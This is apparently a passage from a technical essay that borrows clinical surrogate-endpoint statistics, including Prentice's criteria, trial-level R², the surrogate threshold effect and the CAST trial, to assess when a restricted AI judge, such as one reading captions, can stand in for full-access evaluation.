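System A's true pass rate is 78% and system B's is 66%, but the caption judge gives both the same score, and testing more cases would not reveal the gap. The capture condition holds for the fails but not for the passes, because a pass is more likely to be correct when it comes from A. The judge agrees with full access on 88% of the 2,000 cases, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement might miss the problem.

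Prentice worked through a similar difficulty in breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. A valid substitute must meet two requirements, each of which makes the other harder to meet. Among women without such a diagnosis, the risk of death from breast cancer must be the same with and without screening, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough to include almost every dangerous tumour. Among women with the diagnosis, the risk must also be the same with and without screening, so the definition must be strict enough that earlier screening no longer makes a difference.

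A judge's pass mark creates the same tension. Raising it might make passes from systems A and B equally trustworthy, but it would also fail more cases, and the two systems could then differ among those fails.

A finer surrogate sometimes helps. For tumour response, Prentice suggested adding categories, so that a partial response would count separately from none. A caption judge could likewise report a probability instead of a pass. If it gave A's passes a 95% chance of being right and B's 80%, its scores would contain the gap that the pass mark discards. If it gives both the same probability, the captions probably lack the information that distinguishes them, and a finer scale won't help.

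### The proportion explained

Few surrogates capture everything, so Freedman and colleagues proposed a measure of how much one captures. An analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, β, and then estimates it again after adjusting for the surrogate, βₛ. The *proportion of treatment effect explained* is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If the surrogate captures the whole effect, βₛ is zero and the proportion explained is 1. For systems A and B, the gap is 12 percentage points before adjustment. After adjustment, it is 15 points among the 80% of cases that passed and zero among the rest, which still averages 12 points, so the caption verdicts explain none of the gap.

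Freedman and colleagues tried the measure on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 men. Heart attacks and deaths from heart disease were less common with the drug, and they tested whether lower cholesterol accounted for the benefit. Among men with cholesterol between 230 and 280 after a year, 7.3% had such an event in both the drug and placebo groups, as the capture condition requires. Among men between 180 and 230, the rates were 8.8% with the placebo and 5.0% with the drug, but only eight men in that placebo group had an event.

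The drug's effect, as a log odds ratio, was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol and −0.131 afterwards, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit. The 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

The interval is so wide because the measure divides by the drug's effect, which was only about twice its standard error. The data barely excluded an effect of zero, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can produce a very wide range of values.

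A proportion outside the range 0 to 1 can also be real. Suppose retraining raises a system's true pass rate by 2 points, because improvements visible in the captions add 6 and a deterioration missing from them subtracts 4. The adjusted effect is then −4, and the proportion explained is 1 − (−4/2), or 300%. If the captions instead show a deterioration of 4 points and miss an improvement of 6, the proportion is 1 − 6/2, or −200%. Neither figure can be read as a share of the total effect, because the visible and missing effects have opposite signs.

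The share of an effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. If adjusting for the surrogate reduces a log odds ratio from 2 to 1, the surrogate explains 50% of the effect on that scale. Freedman and colleagues show that the share becomes 73% if the analyst measures the same effect as excess odds.

A reasonably precise estimate of the share of a treatment effect that a surrogate explains requires the effect to be at least four times its standard error. Even then, an analyst may be unable to show that a surrogate explains the whole effect when it does. Under conditions like those of the cholestyramine trial, the analyst would have a 92% chance of showing that such a surrogate explains more than half the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains more than three quarters.

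An overseer would need about 440 full-access verdicts per system for the 12-point gap between A and B to reach four standard errors, and about 6,400 per system for a 3-point gap. With that many verdicts, the overseer has already measured the true difference directly, so the exercise is worthwhile only if the judge will later compare other systems.

Statisticians still use the proportion explained, in more elaborate forms. Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues (2025) report in *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis* that statisticians have no agreed threshold but typically consider a proportion above 0.8 good enough.

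### When a test finds no violation

After adjustment for cholesterol, the drug's remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. Freedman and colleagues conclude only that the data are consistent with the capture condition, and they call this a rather weak form of validation. The data were also consistent with cholesterol explaining less than a tenth of the benefit.

*Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* used data from a cancer trial to test whether treatment still affected five-year survival among patients with the same surrogate outcome. The P values were above 0.10, and the paper declared the criterion satisfied. But a trial that is too small to detect an effect can also produce P values that high.

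Suppose an overseer checks the caption judge by auditing 25 random cases from each system. About 20 from each will be passes. Full access confirms 95% of A's passes and 80% of B's, but with only 20 of each, a standard test would miss that difference about 70% of the time. If the overseer approved a judge whenever the result was non-significant, auditing fewer cases would lead them to approve more bad judges.

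It is better to decide the largest tolerable difference in advance and then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything larger. This takes far more data. If full access confirms 90% of the passes from both systems, ruling out a difference of more than 3 points requires about 770 audited passes from each system.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and Prentice was also "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measures would meet it. In *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) write that statisticians turned to trial-level surrogacy, which pools many trials, partly because a single trial lacks statistical power.

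### Principal surrogacy

A subtler problem with the capture condition is that cases with the same restricted verdict may not be comparable. The judge gives its verdict after the system has acted, so A's passes and B's passes can come from different questions. If A passes mostly on easy questions and B mostly on hard ones, the comparison mixes the difference between the systems with the difference between the questions.

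Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this in 2002. Each patient has a surrogate value under either treatment, S(0) and S(1), and an outcome under either, T(0) and T(1). The pair of surrogate values doesn't depend on which treatment the patient actually gets, so comparing treatments among patients with the same pair is fair. The surrogate is a *principal surrogate* if, for every value s,

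$$P\big(T(1)=1 \mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big) = P\big(T(0)=1 \mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big)$$

This property, *causal necessity*, requires that a change with no effect on the surrogate also have no effect on the outcome. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens add *causal sufficiency*, which requires that a large enough effect on the surrogate come with an effect on the outcome.

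In medicine, a patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so researchers see only one of the patient's two surrogate values. Gilbert and Hudgens estimate the missing one from measurements taken before treatment. An overseer can often observe both by giving the two systems the same questions. This doesn't work for live conversations, where users react to what the system does. Systems whose answers vary randomly may need several runs per question.

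Suppose A and B answered the same 1,000 questions, with the confirmation rates from before.

| Caption verdicts | Questions | A truly passes | B truly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 700 | 665 | 560 |
| Only A passes | 100 | 95 | 10 |
| Only B passes | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Both fail | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The caption judge gives both systems the same verdict on 800 questions, but A actually passes 675 of these and B only 570. Causal necessity therefore fails, and these questions account for 105 of A's 120 extra passes. An overseer can read them to find out what the captions leave out. An overseer can test transcripts in the same way, using recordings of the same words spoken in different tones.

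Causal necessity concerns averages within each group, so it can hold even when individual verdicts change. For example, if an update repaired 50 answers and broke 50 others without changing any caption verdict, the averages would match. An overseer who acts on single cases should count both the repaired and the broken answers.

Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, objects that the definition depends only on what happens in a study that measures both the surrogate and the outcome. People want to use a surrogate later, when they can't measure the outcome and conditions may have changed. Pearl points out that if conditions never changed, correlation would be enough. According to Weir and Taylor, Frangakis and Rubin did want a surrogate to predict well in future studies, but their definition guarantees causal necessity instead. A caption judge that meets the definition for A and B might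 still fail for the next system, which is the one the overseer needs it for.

### Two readings of one record

The main objection to borrowing these criteria is that a biomarker may lie on the causal path to the outcome, whereas the restricted and full-access verdicts are both judgments of the same record.

Much of the language of surrogacy assumes a causal path. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, state the capture condition as a requirement that the surrogate fully mediate the treatment's effect. Prentice also warns about treatments that affect the true endpoint by routes that bypass the surrogate.

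But the formula for the capture condition contains only probabilities, and Prentice extended it to surrogates that don't cause the outcome. In one example, doctors examine a patient's unaffected eye because bleeding has hidden the retina of the other. In another, a later response replaces an earlier one that is hard to measure, so the surrogate cannot have caused the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly notes that principal stratification, the way of grouping patients that principal surrogacy is based on, does not require the intermediate variable to lie on the causal path.

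The objection also raises another problem for the capture condition. If a verdict is a reading of the facts, the judge's error rates may be the same for every system while the probability that a pass is correct varies. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% for every system. When a system is right half the time, 75% of its passes are correct. When a system is right 90% of the time, 96% are. The capture condition fails even though the judge treats both systems alike and ranks them correctly. If two systems differ in how often they are right, the judge can have equal error rates for both and satisfy the capture condition only if it makes no mistakes.

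Freedman and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with cholesterol, which varies within the same person. A single noisy measurement can leave part of the drug's effect unexplained even if the underlying level satisfies the capture condition.

The objection doesn't undermine Prentice's definition, because the definition doesn't involve a causal path. A judge with equal error rates for both systems satisfies the definition if its verdicts are better than chance. The objection also doesn't undermine the requirement that the surrogate carry information about the true endpoint.

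The capture condition is sufficient but not necessary. An overseer who finds a violation should check whether the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. The judge in the A and B example does not, because it rejects 82% of A's wrong answers but only 53% of B's. It fails both tests, so its comparison of the two systems can't be used as evidence.

The proportion explained cannot measure how a treatment works here, because none of the effect passes through the judge. An overseer can instead report both gaps between A and B, which are 0 points from captions and 12 with full access. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes the *strong surrogate* to Lauritzen. This criterion requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. It fails here because a judge's opinion of an AI system's answers does not make them better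 or worse.

Causal necessity is too strict a requirement, since any judge that makes mistakes will sometimes give a right and a wrong answer the same verdict. Looking at the violations is still a good way to find out why the judge fails. If they have nothing in common, the judge may just be noisy, and averaging several verdicts on each case could help. If most of them involve gestures, the captions are probably leaving gestures out, and the overseer should not use that judge to evaluate a change that affects how the system reads gestures.

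## Agreement on single cases and agreement on differences between systems

Prentice's criteria apply to one comparison at a time, but an overseer wants to know whether the caption judge will get the next comparison right. A single past comparison is weak evidence about that, and a collection is stronger evidence if the updates that gained most when judged from captions also gained most when judged with full access.

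*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) bases a validation method on this idea. A measure has *individual-level surrogacy* if patients who do better on it also do better on the true endpoint. It has *trial-level surrogacy* if treatments with larger effects on it also have larger effects on the true endpoint. For a restricted judge, individual-level surrogacy corresponds to agreement on single cases, and trial-level surrogacy corresponds to agreement on differences between systems.

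### An R² for each level

The method starts with two equations for each trial:

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij} \qquad\quad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

Here i numbers the trials and j the patients in each trial, and Z is 1 for patients on the new treatment and 0 for the control group. The treatment's effect in trial i is αᵢ on the surrogate and βᵢ on the true endpoint. The μ terms are the control group's averages, and the ε terms are whatever is left over for each patient. The two measures of surrogacy are squared correlations:

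$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \mathrm{corr}(\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_T)^2 \qquad\quad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \mathrm{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2$$

The individual-level R² is calculated from the residuals, so it measures how closely the two endpoints are associated among patients in the same trial on the same treatment. The trial-level R² uses each trial's treatment effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint. If it is 0.8, effects on the surrogate account for 80% of the variation in effects on the true endpoint across trials. A fuller version also accounts for the control group's average on the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid if both values are sufficiently close to 1, and perfect if both equal 1.

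In the video case, αᵢ is the gain the caption judge measures when a new model replaces an old one, and βᵢ is the gain a careful viewer of the videos would measure. A constant error in the measured gains does not change the trial-level R². If a caption judge always overstated gains by 3 points, its R² would be 1, but it would show a 1-point improvement for a model that had become 2 points worse. An overseer therefore needs the fitted line as well as the R².

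Buyse and colleagues tried the method on advanced ovarian cancer, using time to disease progression as the surrogate for survival. R² was about 0.89 at the individual level and 0.94 at the trial level, so they accepted the surrogate, although it would save little time because most patients died within a year of progression. For an eye disease, they tested whether the change in vision after six months could replace the change after a year. They rejected that surrogate, for which R² was 0.48 at the individual level and 0.69 at the trial level.

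### How far 95% agreement can mislead

High agreement on single cases limits how wrong a comparison can be, but not by much. Suppose the caption judge and the full-access judge disagree on a share d₀ of the old system's cases and d₁ of the new system's. Each pass rate can be off by at most the share of disagreements, so

$$|\alpha - \beta| \le d_0 + d_1$$

With 95% agreement on both systems, the measured gain can be wrong by up to 10 points, which may well be more than the gain itself. The error reaches 10 points when all the caption judge's mistakes are false fails on one system and false passes on the other. If the mistakes are spread evenly, they mostly cancel.

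In Ahmed and colleagues' study of mirages, agreement on single cases was 97.9%, so a comparison between two systems could have been off by about 4 points. However, the two estimates of the best method's improvement differed by only half a point.

### Two surrogates in breast cancer

Some patients with operable breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and those with no tumour remaining afterwards have had a *pathological complete response*. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a meta-analysis by Cortazar and colleagues that tested this response as a surrogate in 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients.

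Among individual patients, those with a complete response had relapses, deaths and similar events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio for event-free survival 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably lengthen event-free survival (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

Critics pointed out that there were only 12 trials, that the patients had different subtypes of the disease, and that the trials compared very different treatments. Some argued that the patient-level association should be enough. Buyse and colleagues disagree, because factors such as tumour stage can make the same patients do well on both endpoints even if a treatment's effects on the two are unrelated. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also holds that patient-level association alone is not sufficient, in guidance quoted by Weir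 and Taylor.

Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, a subtype with its own targeted drugs. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, the individual-level correlation between the two was 0.90. The trial-level R² was 0.85, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00, after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. The surrogate also gives results years earlier, since 20% of patients relapse or die within about 6 years, but it takes about 13 years for 20% to die.

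Both measures are quite informative about an individual patient's outlook, so only the trial-level results distinguish the useful surrogate from the poor one. Similarly, a caption judge could be good at spotting wrong answers and still be useless for choosing between updates.

### Neither level guarantees the other

Schultzberg proves that the two levels are logically independent, using Prentice's conditions as the standard for the individual level. The proof consists of two invented sets of product updates.

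Suppose every update raises a test score by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through whatever the score measures. A higher score is good for users in half of the updates and bad for them in the rest. The effect per point of score is scaled so that the outcome for users always moves by exactly 1 point, up or down. Prentice's conditions hold within every update, but the gain in score does not predict whether users benefited.

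Now suppose that each update moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, while both also vary randomly and independently from case to case. The average gain in score then always equals the average gain for users. But Prentice's central condition fails, because the score of a single case is noisy and knowing which version produced the case still helps to predict the outcome.

A restricted judge could easily resemble the second example, with verdicts too noisy to rely on individually but averages that still compare systems well. The first example is less worrying because it requires a score that points the wrong way in half of the updates, whereas a pass from any sensible judge makes a case more likely to be good. With pass-or-fail verdicts, that property and the capture condition together guarantee the right ranking of two systems, while ordinary agreement does not.

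### A surrogate that got worse

Trial-level surrogacy can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers have used progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. The 2022 review by Buyse and colleagues reports a trial-level R² of 0.98 from 10 trials with 1,744 patients, when doctors could offer only fluorouracil-based drugs after progression. A later meta-analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an R² of 0.46, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.68. The review gives this drop as an example of what can happen when more effective treatments become available after the surrogate has been observed.

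The early figure may also have been too high. In *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) analysed ten trials in advanced disease and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two treatment effects. One trial of 150 patients had shown extreme benefits on both endpoints. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 and R² fell from 0.98 to 0.55. They found no fault in that trial and no good reason to exclude it, but the result is fragile because it depends so heavily on those 150 patients.

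### Why the trial level needs many trials

Each trial contributes one point to the trial-level correlation, however many patients it has. In *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, Ensor and Weir (2019) simulated trials with a true trial-level R² of 0.90. With 5 trials of 60 patients, the typical 95% interval ran from 0.40 to 1.00. With 300 patients per trial, it only narrowed to 0.50 to 1.00, while 30 trials of 300 patients gave 0.67 to 0.96. At the individual level, even the 5 small trials gave a fairly narrow interval, from 0.23 to 0.40.

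Individual-level R² also depends on how coarsely the surrogate and the true outcome are scored. When Ensor and Weir reduced the surrogate to yes or no and the true outcome to seven grades, even a surrogate that had been perfect on the original scale reached an R² of only about 0.48. The R² of a pass-or-fail judge is therefore not directly comparable with that of a judge that gives finer scores.

*Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, puts the minimum at about 10 trials. The researchers had only two trials, so they grouped the hospitals by region and treated the 28 groups as separate trials. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) also mentions splitting one large trial into smaller units.

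An overseer could copy this by splitting one comparison of two systems by topic. Every unit would then involve the same update, so the result would show whether captions track that update's effects across topics but would provide little evidence about other updates.

### Noise can hide a relationship or create one

Sampling error in the measured gains usually makes a surrogate look worse than it is. Schultzberg's main example is a customer-support agent whose developers have an offline test score and the share of customers' problems that the agent really resolves. True gains in the score have a variance of 4 from one update to the next, and sampling error adds 1, so 4/5 of the observed variance is real. For the gains in resolved problems, real variation and error contribute 0.09 each, so half is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed value tends towards

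$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

An analyst who took this at face value would badly underrate the test. Subtracting the known error variances from the observed ones before calculating R² corrects for this. Schultzberg checked the correction in simulations with 200 updates, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both measures. The uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13. The corrected estimate averaged about 0.53, though a single one was typically off by about 0.17.

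That correction assumes that the errors in the two gains are unrelated. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows that related errors can make two effects look related when neither exists. Screening trials that test late-stage cancers as a surrogate for deaths count both in the same people, so a group that happens to include more people with late-stage cancer will tend to have more deaths too. Long and colleagues simulated sets of ten trials, with 20,000 people in each group, in which screening had no effect on either endpoint. An ordinary regression still found a significant relationship between the two estimated effects in 94% of the sets.

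An overseer who judges the same cases from captions and with full access has the same problem. If the sample happens to contain many questions that suit the new system, both sets of judgments will show a gain. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the average estimate of R² from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98.

### The surrogate threshold effect

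Even a well-estimated R² is hard to base a decision on. Sofeu and Rondeau recount Gail and colleagues' objection that no real surrogate reaches an R² of 1 and nobody knows what lower value is enough. Gail and colleagues also object that unless R² is 1, a prediction of the true effect stays uncertain however large the new trial is, whereas a direct measurement becomes more precise with every patient. Germany's health technology agency publishes cut-offs, but *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls them arbitrary.

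Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. To find it, an analyst fits a line through the past trials, draws 95% prediction limits around it, and finds the effect on the surrogate at which the limit nearer to zero crosses zero.

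Suppose that in past updates the full-access gain averaged 0.8 times the caption gain, with a standard deviation of 2 points around that line. The prediction limits lie about 3.9 points above and below the line. The lower limit reaches zero at a caption gain of about 4.9 points (3.9 divided by 0.8), which is the threshold. A caption gain of 3 points would predict a true gain of 2.4, but there would be roughly a one in nine chance that the update had made the system worse. These figures treat the line and the caption gain as exactly known, so a real threshold would be higher.

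In early colorectal cancer, the 2008 analysis by Buyse and colleagues put the threshold at a hazard ratio of 0.93 for disease-free survival. A new treatment would have to reduce the rate of relapse or death by at least 7%, and its whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93. In advanced disease the threshold was 0.86, or 0.77 without the influential trial.

A moderately good surrogate can still support a conclusion if the effect on it is large enough. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*, an analysis of ten prostate cancer trials, found a trial-level R² of 0.78 (interval 0.53 to 0.90) and a threshold hazard ratio of 0.83. A drug that reduced the rate of progression or death by 40% would have a hazard ratio of 0.60, well below that threshold.

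### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg turns the threshold into a rule for product updates. Developers use an update's gain on the offline test to work out the probability that the update helps users. They ship the update if that probability is at least 90% and drop it if the probability is at most 10%. Otherwise they run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. An overseer could use the same rule with a full-access review in place of the A/B test.

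For the support agent, with a true R² of 0.6, the rule ships updates that gain at least 2.94 points and drops those that lose at least 3.02. It ships 14% of updates and drops 6%, leaving about 80% undecided. Even with an R² of 0.9, it leaves more than half undecided. With an R² of 0.6, raising the standard error of the score from 1 point to 2 raises the shipping threshold from 2.94 to 5.18 points.

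These figures assume that the developers know the relationship exactly. When Schultzberg estimated it from 100 simulated past updates and set the limit at 5%, the resulting rule exceeded it in 20% of simulated histories. With 400 past updates, the rule exceeded the limit in 6%.

Schultzberg also applied the rule to real experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R² was 0.023. Noise does not explain this low value, because most of the variation in both measures was real. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule required an A/B test for every change.

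This shows that the rule approves nothing when the scores have almost no predictive power. It is only weak evidence against AI judges, because a headline can attract clicks by being vague rather than clear.

### A judge that is slightly harder on one system

If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, its errors only shrink the measured gains. The trial-level R² is unchanged if those rates stay the same in every comparison, but falls if they vary between comparisons independently of the gains. If the error rates differ between the two systems within a comparison, even a small difference can reverse the result.

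Let τ be the true gain and p the new system's true pass rate. Let Se and Sp be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old system, and let ηₑ and ηₚ be the amounts by which they are higher on the new one. Schultzberg shows that

$$\text{measured gain} = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\tau + \eta_e\,p - \eta_p\,(1-p)$$

In Schultzberg's example, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity 0.95 on the old system. The new system is truly right 65% of the time, 2 points more often than the old one. The judge is 3 points less sensitive to the new system's right answers and equally good at catching wrong ones. In percentage points, the measured gain is

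$$0.85 \times 2.0 - 0.03 \times 65 = 1.70 - 1.95 = -0.25$$

The overseer would see a real improvement as a small loss. The bias is so large because the lower sensitivity affects every case the new system gets right, which is 65% of its cases, while the improvement is only 2% of cases. If the overseer knew only that neither rate differed by more than 3 points between the systems, the true gain could be anything from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

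### How missing detail could have the same effect

Schultzberg mentions that unequal errors can arise because AI judges tend to favour their own outputs, but did not test judges that read captions or transcripts. The formula holds whatever the cause, and a lossy representation could probably also produce unequal errors when an update affects something it leaves out.

Suppose an old and a new video model answer the same 1,000 questions, 200 of them about gestures. The captions rarely mention gestures, so the judge passes only 45% of correct answers to the gesture questions, compared with 95% of correct answers to the others. It passes 5% of wrong answers to both kinds of question. The new model is better than the old one on gestures and slightly worse on everything else.

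| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers about gestures | 63 | 104 |
| Other right answers | 567 | 546 |
| All right answers | 630 | 650 |
| Right answers the judge passes | 567 | 565.5 |
| Wrong answers the judge passes | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| Score from captions | 58.55% | 58.30% |

These are Schultzberg's figures again, with a sensitivity of 90% on the old model, 87% on the new one, and a measured loss of 0.25 points. The judge treats each kind of answer the same way for both models, and its sensitivity is lower on the new model only because more of that model's right answers are of the kind that captions can't confirm.

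The loss is easier to understand one kind of question at a time. For each kind, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. That factor is 0.40 for gestures and 0.90 for the rest, so

$$0.40 \times 4.1 + 0.90 \times (-2.1) = 1.64 - 1.89 = -0.25$$

With this judge, a reversal therefore requires an update that improves one kind of question and worsens the other. If an update improved both, the judge's scores might understate the gain but would not show a loss, apart from sampling error. Swapping the two models is more dangerous for an overseer, because an update that made the system 2 points worse by damaging its grasp of gestures would look like a slight improvement.

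If the captions did not help with gestures, the factor would be zero, and changes in that skill would not affect the score. An overseer can estimate the factor by checking some verdicts on gesture questions against the videos, which takes much less work than collecting a history of updates.

### Which updates belong together

Any forecast from past updates assumes that the next update will resemble them. Schultzberg calls a set of comparable changes an *intervention class* and argues that developers should define the class before estimating anything, because mixing two classes can create a relationship that neither class has on its own.

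Suppose that, on average, prompt edits lower both the test score and the true quality by about 3 points, while new models raise both by about 3. Within each class, the two changes vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so R² is zero. Pooling the classes in equal numbers gives an R² of 0.81. An overseer could use the scores to distinguish a typical new model from a typical prompt edit, but not a good prompt edit from a bad one.

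In a less extreme simulation, Schultzberg combined a class with an R² of 0.72 and a class with an R² of 0.02, which gave a pooled R² of 0.27. Developers who applied the pooled rule to the weaker class would have shipped about a tenth of its updates, and 10.6% of those would not have helped users, although the limit was set at 5%. A rule fitted only to the weaker class would have sent all of its updates to an A/B test.

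Pooling can presumably also hide a relationship that holds within one class of treatment, which is one reason to take the critics of the breast cancer analysis seriously. Medical researchers now have methods for this problem. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* lets the relationship differ between five classes, using 101 trials in advanced colorectal cancer.

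However, a class that is too uniform is uninformative. Buyse and colleagues (2008) note that in two trials where the drug interferon had no overall effect, its effects on progression and survival correlated very poorly across hospitals. They recommend trials of several treatments that differ in how well they work. An overseer likewise needs updates of a kind likely to come up again, with a good spread of gains and losses.

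For a restricted judge, it would make sense to define classes by what the representation omits, for example by giving updates that affect gestures their own class. A few misplaced updates could make the rule's decisions much less reliable. Schultzberg simulated a class in which an unidentified fifth of the updates followed a different and weaker relationship. The average estimate of R² was nearly right, at 0.34 against a true 0.33, but 26% of the updates shipped under the rule did not help users, compared with a promised maximum of 10%.

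### The data an overseer would need

To estimate trial-level surrogacy for a caption judge, an overseer needs at least 10 past updates from one class, and preferably 30 or more. For each update, the overseer needs the gain measured from captions, the gain measured with full access, and the standard errors of both.

Collecting the full-access verdicts takes the most resources. With pass rates near 80%, 500 verdicts per system give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the gain. If true gains also have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, half of the observed variance is noise. Twenty updates would take 20,000 full-access verdicts at that precision, and 80,000 to reduce noise to about a fifth of the observed variance. Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the number of verdicts needed.

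The overseer can avoid the false relationship that Long and colleagues describe by using different cases for the two gains. Or it can judge the same cases both ways, estimate how strongly the errors are correlated, and subtract that as well. It has to judge at least some cases both ways anyway to measure agreement on single cases and the judge's error rates on each system.

The list must include updates that the overseer or the developers rejected. If it contains only updates that did well on the captions, even the corrected estimate can be badly wrong. In Schultzberg's example, the true R² is 0.6, but the list contains only updates with above-average scores and the corrected estimate is 1.

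An overseer has two advantages over medical researchers. Both gains are on the same scale, so the overseer knows in advance that, ideally, they would be equal for every update. The overseer also doesn't have to wait for new trials, because it can rerun the same questions on old versions of a system and on snapshots saved during training. A few weeks of computing and reviewing could produce dozens of comparisons, though the differences between snapshots from one training run may not resemble the changes in the next real update.

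A few published studies come close to this. Schultzberg cites work by Gupta and colleagues on customer-support agents, which compares changes in an AI judge's scores with business outcomes across deployed versions. Du and colleagues compare voice-assistant rankings, but assistants from different developers can differ enormously, and Schultzberg regards comparisons across such different systems as the extreme case of pooling. A judge that ranks them well may still fail to detect whether a small update improved one of them.

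The caption study by Ahmed and colleagues is closer to what an overseer needs, but it covers only four versions of one model, which allow at most three independent comparisons.

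## Clinical surrogates that failed, and why

In the 1980s, extra heartbeats seemed to cardiologists to be a good surrogate for sudden death after a heart attack. In an extra beat, the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Heart attack survivors often have these beats, and those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes the reasoning. Extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical rhythm that soon kills unless a shock restores a normal one. Large studies had linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Several drugs suppressed extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely in the belief that they would save lives.

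A correlation and a plausible mechanism therefore supported the surrogate, but experts disagreed about what this meant for treatment. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory, thought only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. According to a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, which Leefmann draws on, the FDA and drug companies organized a conference to settle what evidence approval should require. Most of the speakers held views that suited the companies. The FDA accepted suppression as an endpoint, although several of its members acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit.

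### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 and tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to an active drug or a placebo. So every patient in the survival comparison had already responded to the drugs, as judged by the surrogate.

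In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died during an average follow-up of 10 months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). In the final count, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, so the death rate was about 2.4 times as high with the drugs.

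Irregular heart rhythms killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The drugs had suppressed a mild rhythm disturbance but apparently caused a lethal one. Fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks that patients survived were about equally common in both groups, so a safety check that counted only these milder events would have passed both drugs.

Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, suggest a mechanism for the CAST result. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, and in tissue that is short of blood, a slowed signal is more likely to circle back and set off the same tissue again. Nearly four fifths of CAST patients had had their heart attack within the previous 30 days, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen their arteries. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have wrongly extended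 the result to different heart conditions, though their evidence that the drug is safe in those conditions is mostly observational. Flecainide is still a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, in people without other heart disease.

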